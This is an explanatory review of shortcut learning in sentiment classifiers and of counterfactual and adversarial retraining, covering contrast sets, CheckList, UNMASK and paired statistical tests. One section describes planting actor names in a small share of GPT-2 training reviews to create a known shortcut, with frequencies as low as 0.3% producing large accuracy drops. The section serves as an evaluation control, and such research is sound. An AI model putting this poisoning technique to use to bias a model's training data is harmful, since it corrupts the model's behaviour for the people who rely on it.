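# Adversarial and counterfactual training against shortcuts in sentiment models, and how far the gains transfer

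## What a shortcut in a sentiment model is, and what retraining is meant to change

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. A sentiment model learns the task from labeled texts, and researchers usually judge it by its accuracy on other texts from the same source. A model can score well on this test by taking a shortcut, which means relying on words that tend to appear in good or bad reviews but don't express the opinion, such as a director's name or a film's genre. One family of remedies retrains the model on texts edited to break the link between those words and the label. How far the improvement carries over to texts unlike the edited ones is a separate question.

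### The data and the models

Most of the experiments use English reviews, because reviewers' ratings serve as labels. IMDb is a set of 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, many of them a long paragraph or more. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of short extracts from film reviews, mostly single sentences. The Amazon data are product reviews with one to five stars. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, took reviews of Kindle books, counted four and five stars as positive and one and two as negative, and split the reviews into sentences. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, combined reviews from six product categories, including fashion, appliances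 and software. Yelp reviews cover restaurants and other businesses. The Twitter data come from SemEval-2017, a shared competition for language-processing systems.

The models fall into four families. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and adds up one learned weight for each word in the text. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, processes the words in sequence and updates an internal state after each one. Pretrained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words in a large body of general text, and researchers then fine-tune them (train them further) on labelled reviews. Generative language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA predict the next word, and a prompt can turn them into classifiers. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) gave GPT-2 a review followed by the options "A: negative" and "B: positive" and compared its scores for the two letters.

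### How "free" becomes a bad word

A shortcut is easiest to see in a bag-of-words model, where every word has a weight you can look up. When Wang and Culotta trained one on the Kindle reviews, it linked the word "free" strongly with negative sentiment. The negative reviews contain many sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", and the model misclassified positive reviews that mentioned a free book.

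"Free" is a shortcut here because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text positive or negative. Other authors use "spurious correlation" or "spurious feature" to mean much the same thing. "Boring" is what Wang and Culotta call a causal feature, a word that one would expect to decide the label if everything else stayed equal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the decision rule rather than the feature, meaning a rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions. A shortcut can also involve a topic rather than a single word. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a LLaMA2-based classifier for Yelp reviews that associated the topic of food with a positive label.

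Ordinary training doesn't remove shortcuts because it adjusts the model only to reduce the average error on the labelled texts, and this objective doesn't distinguish words that are legitimate predictors from words that are predictive by accident. Kaushik and colleagues make the general point that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates the two.

In an invented training set of eight reviews, four are negative and read "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", and four are positive and read "This was a new book that sounded interesting to me". "Free" and "boring" occur in exactly the same reviews. Training changes a word's weight according to the errors on the texts that contain it, so the weights of "free" and "boring" change by the same amount. If they start equal, they stay equal, even if more reviews of the same sort are added.

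We can now change "boring" to "interesting" in the four negative reviews and add the results to the training set as positive examples. We then do the reverse with the four positive reviews.

| Word | Original eight reviews | After adding four "free … interesting" | After also adding four "new … boring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 4 negative, 0 positive | 4 negative, 4 positive | 4 negative, 4 positive |
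| new | 0 negative, 4 positive | 0 negative, 4 positive | 4 negative, 4 positive |
| boring | 4 negative, 0 positive | 4 negative, 0 positive | 8 negative, 0 positive |
| interesting | 0 negative, 4 positive | 0 negative, 8 positive | 0 negative, 8 positive |

The first addition is enough to balance "free" across the labels, but "new" still occurs only in positive reviews, which is a reason to edit in both directions. With all sixteen reviews, only "boring" and "interesting" distinguish the labels, and a bag-of-words model that starts from zero weights gives "free" and "new" no weight. The editors did not have to know that "free" was a problem, because the edit balances every word it leaves unchanged.

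Real data are messier. "Free" is only more common in negative Kindle reviews, not confined to them, and its counts come out level only if every review that contains it gets an edited partner, which Wang and Culotta describe as the ideal case. (They made the partners automatically, by replacing causal words with antonyms.)

### Which correlations count as shortcuts

The counts in the table cannot say which words are the shortcuts, because at the outset "boring" is just as lopsided as "free". Formal definitions run into the same difficulty. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as a pair of a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ for which

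$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y),$$

that is, the attribute shifts the odds of the label. Taken alone, the inequality holds for "boring" too. Their method brings in the missing judgement earlier, by prompting a language model for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept this consequence. They assume that no single feature in a language-understanding problem should carry information about the label, which makes every simple correlation between a word and a label spurious. The fact that context can reverse almost any word ("anything but boring") partly supports this assumption, but it treats "free" and "boring" alike. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while replacing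 "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Eisenstein concludes that telling the two kinds of word apart takes knowledge of the subject, and that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors' identities though not independent of them. Good actors may well appear in good films, but swapping their names should not change the label.

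For sentiment this is the more useful criterion, though it is hard to apply to words like "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) handles such words with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with the opposite label would change that label. "Free" scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity in many sentences, since removing it from "not boring" reverses the meaning, but low on sufficiency, since the word alone doesn't determine the label. A model should use "not" and goes wrong only if it uses nothing else. Equal counts across labels are therefore the right target for "free", but for "not" the model also has to learn how the word combines with its neighbours.

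A lopsided count is also only a fact about the data. Ravuru and Srivastava stress that a trained model may exploit some of the available correlations and ignore the rest. Retraining is meant to change what the model relies on, so checking whether it worked requires tests on the model itself.

### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

A counterfactual example is a text edited as little as possible so that its correct label changes. For instance, replacing "boring" with "interesting" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" changes the correct label from negative to positive. An adversarial example is a text, or its numerical representation, changed so that the model makes a mistake although the correct label stays the same. If replacing "sounded" with "seemed" in the original sentence made a model classify the sentence as positive, the new sentence would be adversarial.

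The two kinds of edit expose opposite faults. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, write $f(x)$ for the model's prediction and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the correct label, and start from a text $x$ that the model classifies correctly. An edited text $\tilde{x}$ shows a fickle model, one that reacts too much, if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x}) = \mathcal{O}(x).$$

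It shows an obstinate model, one that reacts too little, if

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x}) \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

Other papers call the same faults over-sensitivity and over-stability. An example can be counterfactual whether or not the model fails on it, but it is evidence of obstinacy only if the model fails.

A model can change its prediction when a word in a phrase is replaced by a synonym, yet fail to change it when the sentiment of the same phrase is reversed. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller", which BERT correctly labelled negative. Replacing "ultimately" with "lastly" turned BERT's prediction positive, while replacing "unsatisfying" with "satisfying" left it negative.

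The "free" shortcut can also show up with either kind of edit. If "boring" is changed to "interesting", a model that relies on "free" may still predict negative. If "free" is changed to "new", the same model may switch to positive, although the review still calls the book boring. In principle, either kind of edit could help correct the shortcut. But label-keeping edits train the model to keep its prediction when words change, while label-changing edits train it to change its prediction. These aims are compatible only if the edits separate the words that affect the sentiment from those that don't, and automatic edits do this imperfectly. Chen and colleagues point out that a synonym list can turn "the whole race of human kind" into "the whole competition of human kind".

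In research on explaining models, a "counterfactual" is an edit that changes the model's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses this definition and also requires the text to be plausible. Changing "free" to "new" would qualify if it flipped the prediction. Research on shortcuts instead uses the term for edits that change the correct label, and would call this edit adversarial because the correct label stays the same.

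### Strict and loose adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, over texts $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training in the strict sense, which Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set beside it, minimises the loss on the worst permitted change to each text:

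$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, y; \theta) \Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of changes to $x$ that are supposed to leave the label $y$ the same. The inner step searches for the change that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer step updates the model to reduce that loss, and the worst-case change shifts as the model is updated.

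The search takes a lot of computation for text. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions of a text with $N$ words and $M$ possible substitutes for each. The ten-word sentence about the free book would have 60,466,175 altered versions with five substitutes per word. Researchers therefore approximate the search. Some perturb the vectors that represent the words inside the model, where they can follow the gradient of the loss. Others use heuristics to find word substitutions that raise the loss, and repeat the search during training. Yoo and Qi repeat it before each adversarial pass through the data, and Morris and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, repeat it at regular intervals.

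The most common practice in language processing, according to Raina and colleagues, is the simpler one of attacking a normally trained model and adding the successful attacks to the training set. Unless someone repeats the attack as the model changes, those examples stay fixed, so this is adversarial training only in a loose sense. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) uses the term about this broadly, for defences that introduce adversarial examples into the training data. The loosest use also includes counterfactual augmentation, in which an editor can change "boring" to "interesting" without consulting a model's loss or checking whether any model would misclassify the result. Names like Counterfactual Adversarial Training, a 2023 framework by Luu and Inoue that *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites, do not clarify the boundary. A reported benefit of "adversarial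 training" can therefore come from quite different procedures.

### Where to look for a gain

After a model has trained on pairs like the two sentences about the free book, the test closest to its training uses unseen reviews that people or programs have edited in the same way. If the model does well on these, it has not merely memorised the training texts, but it may have adapted only to one style of edit. Yoo and Qi note that most earlier studies of adversarial training on text tested the model only against the attack it had trained on, and they call the resulting improvement "hardly surprising".

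Retraining should help less on the original test set, which contains unedited reviews from the same source, because the shortcut still works there. "Free" leans negative in held-out Kindle reviews for the same reason as in the training data, so a model that stops using it loses information that helps on that test. Steady accuracy would be a good outcome, and a small loss would not by itself mean that the retraining failed.

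Probes further from the training test kinds of changes that it did not cover. For a model trained on antonym swaps, these might be misspellings, changed names, or a sentence such as "I would not call this free book boring". These probes show whether the model has become better at weighing words in general or has only stopped relying on one shortcut. Contrast sets, which researchers make by editing test texts by hand so that the label changes, may be nearer or further depending on how closely their edits resemble the training edits.

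Other domains are the most distant test of whether the gains from retraining transfer. A Yelp reviewer who mentions free parking is probably pleased about it, so a model that has learned from book reviews to distrust "free" may misjudge a restaurant review. Eisenstein gives a reason to hope that retraining will help, which is that word co-occurrence tends to change between domains while word meaning tends to stay the same. A model that relies on "boring" should therefore transfer better than one that relies on "free". But when Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) compared data sets to find shortcuts in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, they found that some genuine sentiment words belong to one domain, such as "delicious" for restaurants and "ambitious" for films. A bag-of-words model trained on film reviews may never have seen "delicious",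 so its accuracy on Yelp depends on its vocabulary as well as on whether retraining has removed its shortcuts.

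## Testing for shortcut reliance before and after retraining

Testing has to start before retraining, because a better score afterwards means little unless earlier tests showed that the model relied on the shortcut. Testing has four steps: building probe sets, checking that the model uses the suspected feature, running the same check on a model with a known shortcut, and comparing the original and retrained models under the same conditions.

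### Contrast sets and consistency

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people who know a data set best should edit its test examples by hand, changing as little as possible and usually reversing the label. In one negative IMDb review, a viewer with high hopes for a film was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. The editors replaced "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy" and changed nothing else. They did not choose edits to defeat a particular model, because such edits would mostly reflect that model's quirks.

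Three annotators spent about 70 hours making and checking edits to 588 reviews, 488 of them for testing. A BERT model scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. The drop is unlikely to mean only that the edited reviews were harder to read, because researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% when labelling a sample of at least 100 originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

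Accuracy on the edited reviews still treats each text separately. Contrast consistency is the share of groups of near-identical texts in which the model labels every member correctly. For a collection $G$ of groups $g$,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \; \prod_{(x,y) \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A single mistake makes the product for the whole group zero.

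The following invented example shows how two models might do on five pairs, each with an original review and an edited version that has the opposite label.

| Pair | Model A, original | Model A, edited | Model B, original | Model B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
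| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Both models score 80% on the originals and 60% on the edited reviews. But model A gets both reviews right in three pairs, a consistency of 60%, while model B does so in only two, or 40%. These are the highest and lowest consistencies possible at these accuracies, since consistency cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies or fall below their sum minus 100%. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, a 2026 contrast-set paper on detecting misogyny, also points out that classifiers with equal accuracy can differ substantially in how they treat minimal pairs.

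Since the two members of a pair have opposite labels, a model that gets exactly one of them right has given both the same label. All three of model B's failures are of this kind, as one would expect from a shortcut in the unedited words, which still point to the old label. In pair 5, model A did change its prediction, but in the wrong direction. A model that always answers "positive" would score 50% accuracy and 0% consistency on such pairs, while random guessing would score about 50% and 25%.

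BERT's consistency on the IMDb contrast set was 77.8%. The two accuracies imply at least 78.0%, so the published figures do not quite agree and should not be used to count how many pairs failed in each way. These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, and the best result on the edited IMDb reviews was 95.7%. They also found much higher consistency on IMDb when they prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Retraining a strong model may therefore do little to improve its score on this probe.

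Failing a contrast set shows that something is wrong with a model, but as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a model can pass and still be flawed, because the editors cannot try every possible edit.

### The three CheckList test types

Contrast sets mostly contain edits that change the label, so they are better at catching models that react too little than models that react too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests for both faults. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. The failure rates below are for BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, where their accuracy was 92.7% and 94.8%, respectively.

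| Test type | Example | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label (minimum functionality test): a simple text with a known label | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not come out negative | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Invariance: a change that should not affect the prediction | Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet about airport staff | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Expected direction: a change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame." to a tweet must not make the prediction more positive | 0.0% | 13.2% |

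Templates make it easy to produce many such tests. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun yields 60 sentences from three negations, four verbs and five nouns. Invariance and direction tests can also use unlabelled text, because they compare two predictions. In the direction test above, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. A commercial model from Google failed it 34.6% of the time.

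For the "free" shortcut, a fixed-label test could use the sentence "I loved this free book". An invariance test could replace "free" with "new", and a direction test could add "I loved it" to a review that mentions a free book. The invariance test isolates the suspected word best, but a changed prediction doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut, because it might react to almost any change of wording, sometimes towards positive and sometimes towards negative. If the model associates "free" with negative reviews, replacing the word should on average move its predictions towards positive, so the tester needs to record the direction and size of each change as well as the failure rate.

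Some failures come from the test rather than the model. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft", but SST-2 has no neutral class, so the testers had to count mid-range probabilities as neutral. Automatic edits can also change the label they are supposed to keep. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to relabel texts that five attack programs had altered. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, three of the programs had changed the correct label about 40% of the time. GPT-4 made errors in an estimated 10–20% of cases, and the rate of changed labels may differ for sentiment, but the result is a good reason to have people check a sample of any invariance test.

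### Checking that the model uses the feature

Low consistency shows that a model fails near the original reviews, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, goes from the training data to a named feature and then to the trained model:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels, 40 at a time, and suggests recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text, for example whether the text contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
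2. **Test the association.** The code runs on 5,000 training texts with equal numbers for each label. A pattern survives if its odds ratio with some label is at least 1.5, the association is statistically significant after a correction for the number of patterns, and both results hold again on texts set aside for the purpose. If 60 of 80 reviews with "free" are negative, the odds are 3 to 1, and if the other reviews are evenly split, the odds ratio is 3. The method then ranks the survivors by strength, coverage and precision and keeps ten.
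3. **Remove the pattern.** For each pattern, the method first looks at texts where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it predicts. It continues only if the model chooses the predicted label more often there than on texts without the pattern. GPT-4o then rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays. The code confirms the removal and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label has survived.
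4. **Measure the change.** The method compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

For a text $x_j$, its edited version $x'_j$ and the associated label $y_k$, the change is

$$\Delta p_j = p_\theta(y_k \mid x'_j) - p_\theta(y_k \mid x_j).$$

If removing "free" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.80 to 0.65, then $\Delta p_j = -0.15$. A feature counts as exploited if the average drop exceeds 0.03 and is significant in a paired test. The rewritten texts work as invariance tests because their labels stay the same, though Ravuru and Srivastava call them counterfactual.

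The method does find shortcuts on other tasks. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, BERT exploited nine of the ten selected features and RoBERTa six. One feature had an odds ratio of 10 in the data, yet neither model met the criteria for exploiting it.

The method selected ten features for each of the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDb, but only five from SST-2 and eight from IMDb occurred in enough texts for the removal test. A BERT model exploited none of the tested features, and the average change in probability was about −0.003 on SST-2 and −0.007 on IMDb.

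Ravuru and Srivastava then tried to remove the IMDb model's dependence on the eight features anyway. Accuracy was 92.07% before these attempts. Retraining only the final layer on groups that balanced each feature across the labels gave 91.85%, and training the model alongside a small one that sees only the suspect features gave 92.04%. A more drastic method, erasing the features' directions from the model's internal representation, reduced accuracy to 72.22%.

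### What the null result covers

The selected features explain much of this. One IMDb feature was the presence of "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible", and one SST-2 feature was the presence of "love", "enjoy" or "liked". All twenty were sentiment patterns of this kind, which a sentiment model ought to use. The 20-point loss when the researchers erased the corresponding directions suggests that those directions carried a lot of legitimate information.

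A model can depend on sentiment words and yet barely react when one is removed. The edit had to preserve the sentiment, so the rewritten review must still express the same opinion in other words. A small $\Delta p$ then means that the model treats the new wording much as it treated the original. Long reviews also contain other evidence, and a prediction that already has a probability of 99% is unlikely to change much. The appendix to *UNMASK* describes these as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", but the test shows only that this BERT model did not depend on those particular words when other words carried the same sentiment.

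The experiment doesn't show whether the model relied on genres, names or topics, because it tested none of these features. Kaushik and colleagues' linear models did learn genre words. UNMASK ranks patterns higher when they are both common and strongly predictive, and in reviews these will tend to be sentiment words. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that a topic or a style can't be written as a simple true-or-false expression. The experiment used one architecture and one random seed, so another model trained on the same data might differ.

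Wang and colleagues did find signs of topic and brand shortcuts with a looser test. They selected words with high attention scores in BERT, meaning words the model weighted heavily when combining information from the text. They then narrowed the list by comparing the words' importance across data sets, and replaced the remaining candidates with synonyms. Human annotators judged words such as "patio" and "burgers" to be shortcuts in Yelp reviews, and "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" in Amazon kitchen reviews. In one review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

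This is weaker evidence of reliance than a consistent change in probability. A high attention score doesn't prove that a word affected the answer, and the edited sentence about "loaf I made fresh" is not normal English, so the model may have been reacting to the odd wording. Still, the evidence is a reason not to conclude from the empty result on SST-2 and IMDb that sentiment models have no shortcuts.

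### Planting a shortcut as a positive control

When a test finds no shortcut, a positive control helps show whether it could have detected one, by running the same test on a model with a known shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues built such models by planting actors' names in IMDb reviews. They cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible. In a small share of the training reviews, they then replaced names so that a "Good" actor appeared in positive reviews and a "Bad" actor in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, with Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler as one pair.

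They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 25,000 of these shortened reviews and tested it on roughly 10,000 others, each with the original name, the Good actor and the Bad actor. The figures that matter are for reviews in which the planted name contradicts the label. With the shortcut in 0.3% of the training set, or 72 reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original name to 54.3% with the Bad actor. On negative reviews it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the Good actor. The average drop was

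$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(84.1 - 54.3) + (69.9 - 33.4)\big] \approx 33 \text{ points}.$$

Reliance grew steeply with frequency. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on negative reviews when the Good actor replaced the original one. Each column is a separate set of training runs with a different actor.

| Share of training reviews with the shortcut | Morgan Freeman | Meryl Streep | Tom Hanks | Cate Blanchett |
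|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 15.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| 0.3% | 24.1 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 29.6 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 67.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |

At a frequency of 1%, the models misclassified almost every negative review that named the Good actor. Average accuracy on reviews with the original names stayed between 77% and 78% at all of these frequencies, so the ordinary test didn't reveal the problem. At 0.1%, the effect was large for two actors and almost absent for the other two, so anyone who had trained only the Tom Hanks model would have concluded that 0.1% is harmless. The experiment can't separate the influence of the name from that of the random seed.

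The association doesn't have to be perfect either. Eshuijs and colleagues use "purity" for the share of an actor's planted reviews that have the associated label. With a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, so that one planted review in five contradicted the shortcut, the average drop was still 4 points.

UNMASK's empty result does not rule out shortcuts based on rare names. GPT-4o received 40 texts at a time, and a name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews would appear on average 0.12 times per batch. It would rarely recur within a batch, so GPT-4o would have little chance of detecting it, even though the GPT-2 models lost 33 points at this frequency. A researcher can test how rare a name can be before UNMASK misses it by planting names at several frequencies and running the whole procedure, including the search for candidates.

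The control is most informative about shortcuts like the planted one, a single name that is easy to swap. A topic may be harder to swap because it can be spread over dozens of words. These GPT-2 models were also given only two sentences and were much less accurate than the BERT models above. A model given a full review might rely less on a name.

### Making the comparison fair

The researcher runs the tests on both the original model and the retrained one. Suppose the original training set has 2,000 reviews and editors add a counterfactual version of each. The augmented model then trains on 4,000 texts, and it might improve only because it has more data. A size-matched baseline, trained on 4,000 unedited reviews, rules out this explanation. It should have the same number of training steps and the same learning-rate search as the augmented model.

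Editing reviews takes much more work than collecting ordinary ones. At the pace of the IMDb contrast set, about seven minutes per review, 2,000 edits would take roughly 240 hours, while additional IMDb reviews come with ratings that already serve as labels. The size-matched baseline shows whether edited texts are more useful for training than the same number of ordinary ones. Someone with a fixed budget would also want a baseline with as many ordinary reviews as the same money could buy.

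Both models need several training runs with different random seeds. The spread between the actor columns shows how much runs can differ, and Gupta and colleagues saw large differences between seeds until they tuned the learning rate for each model. They then averaged over three seeds, which is not many for detecting small gains. The researcher should report the individual runs as well as the average and should choose settings on validation data, because picking the run that does best on a probe makes the probe part of training.

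Training and test edits should come from different people or programs, so that a model cannot gain merely by adapting to one style of edit. For the same reason, a model trained on CheckList sentences should not be tested on others from the same templates. Gardner and colleagues edited reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers had also edited, so that the two sets of edits could be compared directly. A model trained on the crowdworkers' edits can be tested on Gardner and colleagues' expert edits of the test reviews, provided that its training set contained no version of those reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava kept all their generated edits out of training, so that they could not mistake adaptation to the edits for a real reduction in shortcut use.

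Even a fair comparison can be too small to settle the matter. The common IMDb test sets have 488 reviews. If a model gets 90% of them right, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{488}} \approx 0.027,$$

or about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. The model's accuracy on all reviews of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 87.3% and 92.7%. For a consistency of 77.8% the interval is wider, about 3.7 points either way. The pair is the unit here, so 488 pairs do not count as 976 independent observations.

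Suppose the baseline gets 439 of the 488 reviews right and the retrained model gets 451, a gain of 2.5 points. If the two models had been tested on different samples of this size, the difference would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points and could easily be due to chance. But they were tested on the same reviews, and most of the uncertainty comes from how hard those reviews happen to be, which affects both models. A paired test removes this shared uncertainty by using only the reviews that exactly one model gets right.

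Let $b$ be the number that only the retrained model gets right and $c$ the number that only the baseline gets right. With $n$ reviews in all, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its approximate standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b = 16$ and $c = 4$, the margin shrinks to about 1.8 points. If retraining made no difference, each of these 20 reviews would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time. With $b = 36$ and $c = 24$, the gain is the same, but the margin is 3.1 points and chance is again a reasonable explanation. The paired test is more precise when the models make mostly the same mistakes, but it requires each model's prediction for every review.

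The gain can also vary with the training seed, so a paired test on one baseline and one retrained model compares only those two runs. Using more seeds makes the average over training runs more reliable, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from testing on only 488 reviews, because every run is evaluated on the same ones.

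## Making counterfactual training examples

Making a counterfactual example means choosing which words to change, writing the replacements, and checking that the sentiment has reversed. People do this fairly well but slowly. Programs cost almost nothing to run, but they often change a review's label without reversing its sentiment.

### Human revision

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and sampled 2,500 of the others, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make it fit the opposite label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected the revisions over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and kept one acceptable revision per review. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision, which left 2,440 pairs: 1,707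 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

Workers took about five minutes per revision in the pilot studies and earned $0.65 for each. At two revisions per review, the whole set would have taken them more than 400 hours and cost $3,250, not counting the researchers' time.

Paid workers make a wider variety of edits than a list of antonyms can produce. Kaushik and colleagues describe eight common types, some of them simple. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others kept the praise but undercut it, as when a review that had called the world of Atlantis fantastic was changed to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". Workers also put quotation marks around words to suggest sarcasm.

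Two workers revising the same review usually changed different parts of it. On average, both had edited 25.5% of the positions that either had edited, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. A single revision therefore shows the model only one of several ways to reverse the sentiment.

Revisions also leave traces in the text, which let BERT tell revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These traces don't predict the label by themselves, because workers edited both positive reviews to be negative and negative reviews to be positive. But Kaushik and colleagues note that a model could learn to recognise revised reviews and treat them differently.

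### Replacing words with antonyms

Wang and Culotta automated the whole process. The difficult part is telling causal words like "boring" from shortcuts like "free". Their method has six steps:

1. Train a bag-of-words classifier (logistic regression) and collect the words with large weights, about 200 per data set.
2. Delete one of these words from a text that contains it. Among texts with the opposite label, each with a high-weight word of its own deleted, find the one whose remaining words are most similar. The similarity score comes from BERT's internal vectors.
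3. Repeat this for every text that contains the word and take the best match, which Wang and Culotta call the closest opposite match. If it scores above 0.95, treat the word as causal.
4. Look up the word's antonyms and accept only those whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign. If there are none, try the antonyms of its synonyms.
5. In each training text, replace every causal word with an antonym and reverse the label. Texts without a causal word get no edited partner.
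6. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

"This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match with a score of 0.977 because only the opinion differs. The word "free" is less likely to pass the test, because a negative review usually still contains its complaint after "free" is deleted, so it won't closely resemble a positive one.

The high threshold makes the method precise but narrow. It selected 32 words for IMDb, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. For the Kindle reviews, they agreed on 19 of 23. But the annotators found more than 260 causal words in each data set's full vocabulary, so the method missed over 90% of them.

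Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on texts that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. For IMDb they used the workers' revisions, both whole and split into sentences, and for Kindle they edited 500 sentences themselves. The table gives percentage accuracy on the edited texts, with accuracy on the original test set in brackets.

| Counterfactual examples added | IMDb reviews | IMDb sentences | Kindle sentences |
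|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 (81.6) | 60.5 (71.1) | 51.4 (88.8) |
| Antonyms, causal words found automatically | 74.4 (74.2) | 66.0 (68.5) | 62.4 (86.6) |
| Antonyms, causal words picked by people from the high-weight words | 81.8 (76.0) | 69.6 (67.9) | 66.2 (88.2) |
| Antonyms, causal words picked by people from the whole vocabulary | 85.7 (77.3) | 72.6 (68.5) | 72.0 (75.2) |
| Human revisions | 86.9 (81.8) | 76.2 (70.5) | – |

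The fully automatic method gained 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points on the edited tests. Wang and Culotta's abstract gives a range of 12 to 25 points, but that range fits the runs in which people picked the words from the whole vocabulary, where the gains were 24.2, 12.1 and 20.6.

They also write that training with about 50 causal words supplied by people gives accuracy comparable to training on 1,700 human revisions. This looks optimistic, because in their own analysis the gains level off at about 100 words. A classifier using the 65 words that people picked from the IMDb high-weight list scored 5 points lower than one trained on human revisions. With 282 words, the gap was about 1 point. Marking 282 words is still far less work than revising 1,707 reviews.

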